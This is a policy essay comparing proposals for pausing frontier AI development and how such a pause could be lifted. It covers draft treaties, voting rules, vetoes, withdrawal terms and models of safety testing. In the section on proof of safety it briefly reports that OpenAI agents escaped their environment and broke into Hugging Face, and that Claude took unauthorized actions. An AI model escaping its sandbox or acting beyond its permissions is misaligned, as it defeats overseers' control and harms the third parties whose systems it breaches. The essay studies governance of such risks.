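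A July 2026 plan would slow AI development instead of stopping it. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so". Because development would continue, governments would not need to vote to restart it, but they would have to agree on its speed.

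### Two draft treaties with opposite voting rules

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, holds that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Its technical governance team has written two draft treaties. Both ban superintelligence and any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025 about thirty models had already been trained with more than ten times that many, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Companies could keep running their existing models. Both drafts also restrict research that would make AI more capable and require states to put large groups of AI chips in monitored buildings. Both treaties would have unlimited duration.

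The earlier draft, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It creates an agency with an Executive Council of fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected for two years. The seats copy the Security Council's, but no member has a veto. The parties could loosen the pause in three ways:

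1. **Raise the limit.** The agency's staff propose a higher limit. If the Executive Council has not reached consensus after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough.
2. **Make an exception.** Two thirds of the Executive Council can authorize larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or safety testing, if the agency's director-general considers them safe.
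3. **Amend the treaty.** A third of the parties must first support considering the amendment, and then every party must accept it. If the Executive Council recommends the amendment, silence counts as consent, but any party can still defeat it by objecting within ninety days.

The treaty's first article forbids superintelligence "by any means", so only an amendment could clearly permit it. A majority could relax the details of the pause, but any single party, even one with no AI industry, could keep the main ban in force by blocking an amendment. If every UN member joined, each of the 193 governments would have the equivalent of a reverse veto.

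The line between the first route and the third is unclear. The Executive Council may change definitions and methods by majority, but a "fundamental" revision needs an amendment. If the limit rose a hundredfold, a government that opposed the change would call it fundamental. The dispute over the double veto was similar, because the vote needed depended on how members classified the question. Under the treaty's dispute procedure, the disagreement would probably go to the Executive Council, which would decide it by majority.

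In the second draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, replaced the fifteen members with two, the United States and China. They argue that these two countries lead in AI, and that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments have to consent. The two could add other members later. All decisions to act need consensus, and each member can veto what the agreement's technical body decides. Getting from a pause to renewed development would take roughly these steps:

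1. Researchers gather evidence that more capable AI would be safe. If they need a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve it in writing.
2. The technical body tests models and assesses the evidence. The two governments must agree on its director-general.
3. The technical body raises the limit or allows an exception for a larger run. Either government can veto this.
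4. The two governments amend the ban on superintelligence by consensus. Other parties can recommend amendments but have no vote.
5. Companies start training. Unless the amendment also changed the monitoring rules, they still need both inspectors' approval for each large run, and the technical body can order a run to pause.

Only the United States and China could stop the process, and either could do so at any of these steps. The authors intended amendments to be difficult. They write that the need for consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to weaken it.

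The inspectors' approval resembles the holds on Iraq's imports because either inspector can refuse, and the draft does not require a reason. In the earlier draft, a training run of this size counted as approved if the agency did not respond within thirty days, though the agency could extend that period without limit. MIRI's team therefore moved from a deadline to individual consent, the reverse of the Security Council's 2002 change for Iraq.

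### What the two governments would have to be shown

The articles of the second draft contain no test for lifting the ban. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions might include a research field with years of success in solving safety problems, an established consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. They add that leaders may want progress on unemployment, concentration of power, and geopolitical instability.

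The longer list would give each government more reasons to refuse. A government could accept that a system was safe and still block it because of lost jobs, much as a Security Council member could cite Iraq's general "policies and practices" to keep the ban on sales. But it may be too early to write a test, because researchers don't know what convincing proof of safety would look like, and a test written now could turn out to be too easy. The authors expect that a halt might need to last decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

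They also describe a path in six stages, from early talks to the "safe implementation of superintelligence". The world works on the safety problems in the fifth stage and puts the solutions into practice in the sixth, but the plan does not specify who decides that the fifth stage is over. Readers debated this gap in *New report*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where one objection was that the treaty has no exit plan.

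A veto could also stop the two governments from tightening the pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would after three years achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is above the 10²⁵ mark that GPT-4 was the first to pass. The research restrictions are meant to prevent this. If they fail, the director-general can lower the limit at once, but the lower limit lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. If either refused, the limit would return to its previous level, and the AI that companies could lawfully build would keep improving.

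### Leaving the agreement

Under both MIRI drafts, a country may withdraw on twelve months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The wording comes from arms control treaties, but withdrawal has more consequences here than under those treaties. Before it leaves, the country must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other parties may still sabotage or attack its facilities if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

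Japan was lawfully hunting whales the day after it left the whaling treaty. A country that left this agreement could not lawfully restart AI development so quickly, because it would have given up the means to do so. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such terms are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

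The drafts also borrow their three-yearly review conferences from arms control, but neither gives the conference power to end the ban. MIRI's team did not copy the provision in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that let a majority of parties decide, after 25 years, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

### Approving one model at a time

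The campaign group PauseAI (2025) proposes that an international agency approve large training runs individually. The proposed pause covers general AI models that have more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), use more than 10²⁵ operations in training, or are expected to score above 86 percent on a standard knowledge test. The agency could allow such a model only if its safety "can be guaranteed", and only under strong democratic control. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may have no solution and says that the agency should then never allow these models.

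Development could therefore resume one approved model at a time, without a vote to end the pause. But PauseAI does not explain how the agency would vote, so it is unclear whether one government could block an approval. The proposal also has no terms for withdrawal.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would make continued development, rather than a pause, the default. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose letting companies keep developing large models while government safety institutes test them at intervals. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the country where it is being developed would have to make sure that work on it stops. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an article on the plan, argues that many people see an immediate global pause as politically unpalatable.

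The proposal has no procedure for restarting a paused model. Presumably the developer would change the model or produce new evidence, the institutes would test it again, and the government would let work continue once the institutes were satisfied. It is unclear which institutes would have to be satisfied. If all of them must agree, one institute could keep the pause in force. If the developer's own national institute can decide alone, each country could lift the pause for its own companies.

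The second reading may be closer to how testing works in practice. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to examine sensitive details only of models built in its own country, so other institutes would have to trust its results. Proving that a system is safe is also harder than finding a danger, and they quote the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A developer may therefore have no agreed way to end a pause.

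Other proposals would let a joint laboratory continue development. Scholefield and colleagues describe a treaty by Tolga Bilge under which only such a laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations, and nobody could go above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a similar institution. Their draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), refers to a moratorium that lasts until experts and policymakers are confident that very powerful AI can be developed safely. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no exception for a joint laboratory.

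### The terms compared

| Proposal | What it stops | End date | Who can lift it, and by what vote | What must be shown | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute) | Development of superintelligence | None | Not stated | Scientific consensus on safety and control; strong public support | Not stated |
| Earlier draft treaty (MIRI) | Superintelligence, training above 10²⁴ operations, related research | None | Majority of the Executive Council for the limits; all parties for the main ban | Not stated | Twelve months' notice, after giving up AI chips |
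| Second draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | The same | None | The United States and China, by consensus | Not stated in the articles; examples in the report | The same |
| Proposal of February 2025 (PauseAI) | General AI models above set limits | None; possibly permanent | An international agency, model by model; vote not stated | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | Not stated |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Any model that safety institutes find too risky | None | Not stated; presumably the institutes | Not stated; presumably acceptable risk | Not stated |

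Governments wrote none of these texts and have themselves agreed to much less. Scholefield and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI as the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state decides this for itself, so it can also lift its own ban without asking the others. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members promised to set up a scientific panel on AI. The panel could help show whether scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, but the compact gives it no power to impose or lift a pause.

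### The Security Council and the veto

Neither MIRI draft asks the Security Council to impose the pause. Both say that before a state sabotages or attacks another country's AI facilities, it should normally take steps such as appealing to the Council and imposing trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans. Scher and colleagues add that their Executive Council could refer violations to the Security Council, as can happen under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

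Scher and colleagues do not discuss the veto in their comments on these provisions, though it would limit what an appeal could achieve. The United States and China could each veto action against themselves or a country they protect. If the Security Council did impose open-ended sanctions on another state for AI violations, France, Russia or the United Kingdom could use a reverse veto to keep them in force even after the United States and China had agreed to lift the pause. Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on Iran as a precedent and note that the Council lifted most of them after the 2015 deal. The snapback had restored those sanctions by the time the paper was published in November 2025.

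PauseAI objects to vetoes at an earlier stage. It wants a new way of making treaties that is "impervious to vetoes by any single country", because ordinary negotiations are slow and easily blocked. It also calls the participation of the United States and China crucial. These aims are hard to reconcile, since either country could block a treaty by refusing to join. The previous version of its proposal, PauseAI (2024), was even easier to block, because it required every UN member state to sign. Neither version objects to vetoes over ending a pause.

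The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* also criticizes summits that depend on unanimity, and proposes a process modelled on a constitutional convention of states. According to PauseAI's *CBPAI*, PauseAI has joined a coalition, named after the Baruch Plan, that aims to prevent vetoes over AI. In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy, with no veto to protect a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Baruch's rule applied to punishing violators, so it would not by itself stop one country from vetoing an end to the controls.

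## Whether a jointly imposed AI pause could be lifted

AI companies took up the question of how an AI pause would end only in 2026. Dawn reported that in June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said a meaningful pause would need rules on what would trigger or lift it and who would oversee it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development, because the world did not yet have them. By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said that development needed to slow down (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

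OpenAI and Anthropic now share data on how fast their models are improving, but Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported in December that they disagree on how to measure the pace of improvement and on when to slow down. Both companies are in the same country, and they have only been discussing how a slowdown would start.

### The fear that a pause would never end

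The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a brief moratorium could become "a de facto permaban". He describes two ways this could happen. People give much more weight to immediate downsides than to distant ones, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water, so officials might decide "not today" each time a launch date arrived. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, in which case they would have good reason to wait a few decades, and so would their successors.

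Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases. He worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. Most pause treaties would create such a body. A veto over resumption would add a third risk, because one government could prolong the pause even if every other government was ready to lift it.

He argues against long delays because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence is launched successfully. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. When he allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it can be much longer if the risk starts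 very high and falls slowly.

These results depend on counting only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count too. He also says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for rushing towards superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

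Others expect a pause to end too soon. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose expected some countries to stay out. As they caught up, the pausing countries would come under pressure to resume quickly and would fight with each other over when to do it. A pause is likely to collapse if it leaves out serious competitors, but it could last too long if it covers and controls all of them.

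The leading advocates of a ban do not want it to be permanent. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website for their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that monitoring could not last forever. They expect that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that somebody would get around the ban. They propose using biotechnology during the ban to make human researchers far more intelligent, until those researchers could build superintelligence safely at the first attempt.

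Their strongest argument is that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If developers release a superintelligence they can't control, nobody gets a second chance, whereas governments can still end a pause that has gone on too long. Bostrom could fairly reply that people who die during the pause don't get a second chance either. The biotechnology plan is also a poor condition for lifting the pause, because many countries restrict the genetic modification of embryos and a treaty could hardly specify how intelligent the researchers must become.

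Some earlier moratoriums were lifted, and others became permanent. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments, and a conference the following February replaced the halt with safety rules. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months. It never restarted them, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. The biologists wanted to resume their own work, while Germany had a strong movement that had spent decades trying to get the reactors closed. An AI pause would have some supporters who wanted to resume development later and others who wanted to end it permanently.

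### Who would vote against resuming

A state that trails in AI may fear that its rival will get further ahead once the limits are lifted. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. If Beijing did pause, that lead would give it a reason to oppose lifting the pause, especially if the United States had more advanced chips waiting in its data centres.

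The strength of this motive depends on what the pause stops. If it only caps how capable AI may become, the trailing state can keep developing AI up to the cap while the leader stands still. Once the trailing state has caught up, it has less to fear from development resuming. The leader would want the cap raised before its rival reached that level, so the two states could swap positions during the pause.

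A leader might also be content to stay ahead without further effort. A post on the blog Live in the Future accused Anthropic of proposing to freeze the industry just when Anthropic led on revenue, at $47 billion a year. But by the post's own estimate, a six-month pause would cost the leading companies more than $60 billion in combined annual revenue, so the leader would lose heavily too. A government could have a stronger motive than a company, since existing models might be enough to preserve a military advantage. But according to Huamani and Chan, the American government has so far resisted a slowdown because it doesn't want to lose its edge over China.

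A permanent member might also veto lifting the pause because it honestly thinks the new systems are unsafe. If it is right, its veto does what the pause was meant to do. But a state with any other motive can give the same reason. A government that fears falling behind can always ask for another year of safety tests instead of admitting that fear.

Governments could even agree on the risk and still disagree on when to resume. Rearranged, Bostrom's formula for the best launch date says to launch once the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

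P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. A country whose people have 30 years left on average would launch after about seven years, at a risk of 24 percent. A country whose people have 50 years left would wait about eleven years, until the risk was 15 percent. If both had to agree, the second would decide.

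The two countries are invented. Bostrom does not apply his formula to voting, though he concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch. Few governments would knowingly accept a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. A government that gave weight to future generations would insist on a much lower risk, and no safety test could resolve its disagreement with the others.

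### What would count as proof of safety

Public appeals for a slowdown tend to set conditions nobody could measure. In a statement hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged companies to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race. Progress on safety and the pace of the race have no common unit, so any company or government could claim the condition had or had not been met.

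Whoever judges whether a condition such as "shown to be safe" has been met can also make it stricter, as the United States did over Iraq. A government could do the same with AI without acting in bad faith. PauseAI expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change as AI improves, and warns against relying entirely on model tests. Both points are sensible, but they mean that a system could pass every test on the list and still not meet the condition.

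Even the companies do not yet say they could meet a demanding standard. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment the month before and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development in response.

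Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions. It wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). An inspector can check whether a company has done those two things. Before lifting a pause, though, governments would want to know whether a more capable model would stay under control for years in ordinary use, which is much harder to check.

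Bostrom's model of safety testing shows that a good test record may prove little. In the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. If nobody improved the systems between tests, one with a 10 percent risk would pass five in a row 59 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk would do so 33 percent of the time. Five passes are therefore less than twice as likely from the safer system. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but two governments could look at the same five passes and reasonably disagree about whether to resume development.

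The pause itself may hold back the evidence needed to lift it. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a finished but unreleased system. Belrose similarly complained that a pause would leave researchers testing their ideas on weak models. This objection is serious for a total ban on training, but less so for a ban that allows supervised experiments.

Researchers could also learn from the models they already have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while a team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. But the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and a decision to lift the pause would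 depend on models of that scale.

An outside judge would need discretion to decide whether AI is safe, unlike whether the Lockerbie suspects had arrived in the Netherlands, so governments would fight over who was appointed. A treaty could limit that discretion by listing in advance the permitted grounds for refusing to lift the pause and requiring an objector to name the test that would satisfy it. A government that refused on other grounds, such as lost jobs or a rival's lead, would then at least be openly breaching the treaty. No pause proposal discussed here contains such a rule.

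### How far the Council comparison holds

Unlike the targets of UN sanctions, the states with the most to gain from ending an AI pause would be members of the body that imposed it, probably with vetoes. They would also own most of the chips and employ most of the experts, so if one of them was blocked from lifting the pause, it could leave the agreement and resume development.

Suppose the United States wanted to resume and China refused. If the United States left the pause, China's veto would restrain only China and whoever else stayed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. For the same reason, no major power could easily stay paused after another had resumed. China would therefore have good reason to accept an agreed resumption with inspections before the United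 States left. But an impatient government could also threaten to leave in order to force a premature resumption.

A reverse veto over AI would therefore be only as strong as the verification and enforcement behind it. If states could easily leave the agreement, the veto would only delay the resumption of AI development. If a state had to give up its chips before leaving and then risked attack, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaties provide, the veto could be stronger than any on the Security Council. It would also be unequal in practice, since a small country could do little if a superpower ignored its veto.

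The Australian Institute of International Affairs article argues that inspectors can examine nuclear centrifuges but can't examine an AI model in the same way. It adds that within a year of tighter American export controls, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced phone chips that the controls were meant to prevent. Bostrom thinks inspectors could confirm that a country's biggest AI centres were idle. Both can be right, because a data centre is large and hard to hide, while a better training method may fit in a short document.

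A government can lift a restriction quickly when it alone controls it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls within weeks, after one of its bureaus reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The case is weak evidence about how long a joint ban on development would last, because no rival state had a vote and the restriction concerned access to finished models.

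### Progress during the pause

The longer a pause lasts, the more abruptly AI could advance when it ends. Belrose noted that the computing power a given sum buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it grows 4-fold in five years and 16-fold in ten. Training methods also improve, and by an estimate already mentioned, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 in five years. If both trends continued through a five-year pause, the same budget would buy nearly a thousand times as much effective training at the end as at the start.

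The real figure would probably be lower, because researchers need large experiments to find some improvements, and a treaty could restrict research and chip production. Existing models could raise it. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In April 2026 one of its models sped the code up about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. A company that could still run such a model during a pause could use it to look for better training methods.

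This hidden progress gives a cautious government a stronger reason each year to refuse to lift the pause, since the first systems trained after it would be a bigger jump from anything already tested. The progress can also make refusal futile. Bostrom mentions the possibility that a pause lasts until people can build dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware, when nobody could enforce it.

Secret AI work by one member would distort the vote further. Anthropic wants verification partly so that nobody can use a slowdown to "jump ahead in secret" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A government that cheated undetected would have a strong reason to vote to keep the pause, because the pause would hold back only its honest rivals. A member that suspected cheating would want to resume development even if it thought the technology was unsafe. Besides catching violations, good inspections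 would therefore make members' votes more honest.

### Five ways to write the ending

No government has applied any of the following rules to AI, so their likely effects have to be inferred from the cases and models above.

The main risk of an open-ended pause that can be lifted only by unanimity is that it ends too late. Requiring every member's agreement gives the best protection against lifting the pause too early, but it also lets a member with a private motive hold out indefinitely. If leaving is easy, a long deadlock could end with a walkout and no safety rules. The United States and China might accept the rule if only they had vetoes, since each would be sure that the other could not lawfully resume without its consent. They have at least discussed the danger at the highest level. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the agenda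 for a meeting of their presidents. If more states had vetoes, a leading state would be less likely to sign, because it could not count on the pause ever ending.

**A sunset clause** risks ending the pause too early. The government least committed to the pause could let it lapse, whatever the state of safety research. Companies would also stockpile chips and prepare training runs for the day after it expired. Rivals would accept a sunset clause more readily than any of the other four options, since they would know in advance the most they could lose. Bostrom suggests something similar for a time when American and Chinese projects are level, with large training runs suspended for a fixed period while inspectors check the main centres. A sunset clause suits a pause meant for a specific job, such as installing monitoring, but is a very bad fit for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, because governments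 would have to keep renewing the pause for decades.

A supermajority lies between these two. Suppose five governments judge a system independently, and each is 80 percent likely to approve it if it is safe and 30 percent likely if it is not. These numbers are made up.

| Votes needed to resume | Safe system approved | Unsafe system approved | Safe system approved if one member always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
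| Five of five | 33% | 0.2% | Never |
| Four of five | 74% | 3% | 41% |
| Three of five | 94% | 16% | 82% |

Unanimity can still work if members refuse only out of honest doubt. If the five reviewed a safe system every year and judged it afresh each time, they would have a 98 percent chance of approving it within ten years. One member that always refused would reduce that to zero. Requiring only four votes would stop a single member from blocking approval, but it would also give an unsafe system a 27 percent chance of being approved over ten yearly reviews. A treaty with a supermajority rule should therefore require new evidence before each new vote. In practice, the governments would rely on many of the same tests and make some of the same mistakes, so requiring more of them to agree would protect less than the table implies.

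The United States and China would dislike being outvoted on AI by countries that have no leading AI companies. They might accept it more easily if the other voters had leverage, as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea do through the machines and memory they supply for AI chips. The voting rule could also require the majority to include at least one of the two. Neither could then hold the other back alone, and the other countries could not overrule both.

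**Lifting in stages by capability level** makes both mistakes less harmful. The gene-splicing rules that replaced the 1974 halt took roughly this approach, requiring stricter laboratory precautions for riskier experiments. For AI, members would raise the permitted capability level in steps and study each new generation of models before allowing the next. That would give researchers evidence they can't get under a total ban. The American government did something similar in 2026 when it lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. According to Newsday, Fable 5 became widely available, while the stronger Mythos 5 went only to American organizations that the government had approved.

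The main danger is that systems behave well at several levels and then fail at the next, after members have become used to approving them. Lifting the pause in stages can also cause delay if every step needs unanimous consent, as the long procedure for suspending the Iraq sanctions did. Members could let the lower steps take effect unless a majority objected by a deadline, and require a positive vote only for the highest ones. The levels would have to be defined by what systems can do, since a fixed limit on computing allows more capable systems as training methods improve. A state that is behind in AI would probably sign, because each cap would give it time to catch up. The leading state would be harder to persuade for the same reason, although it could start selling better models sooner than under an all-or-nothing vote.

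**Lifting with a snapback** makes it easier for a doubtful government to agree to resume, because it could restore the pause if something went wrong. This helps prevent the pause from ending too late, but offers limited protection if it ends too early. The UN could put Iran back under sanctions by restoring the old resolutions. A restored AI pause could stop new training, but it could not make developers forget what they had learned or recover every copy of a leaked model. The first failure might also be a catastrophe that left nobody alive to restore the pause.

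A snapback clause that let states restore the pause would need inspectors and chip monitoring to stay in place after the pause ended, or the restored pause could not be enforced. Russia and China regard the Iranian snapback as misused, so China would presumably resist a version that one Western state could trigger. The United States would object that a trailing rival could restore the pause whenever American companies pulled ahead. China and the United States might both accept a clause that required agreement from several states and a listed event, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. Under such a clause, the restored pause would expire after six months unless members voted to extend it.
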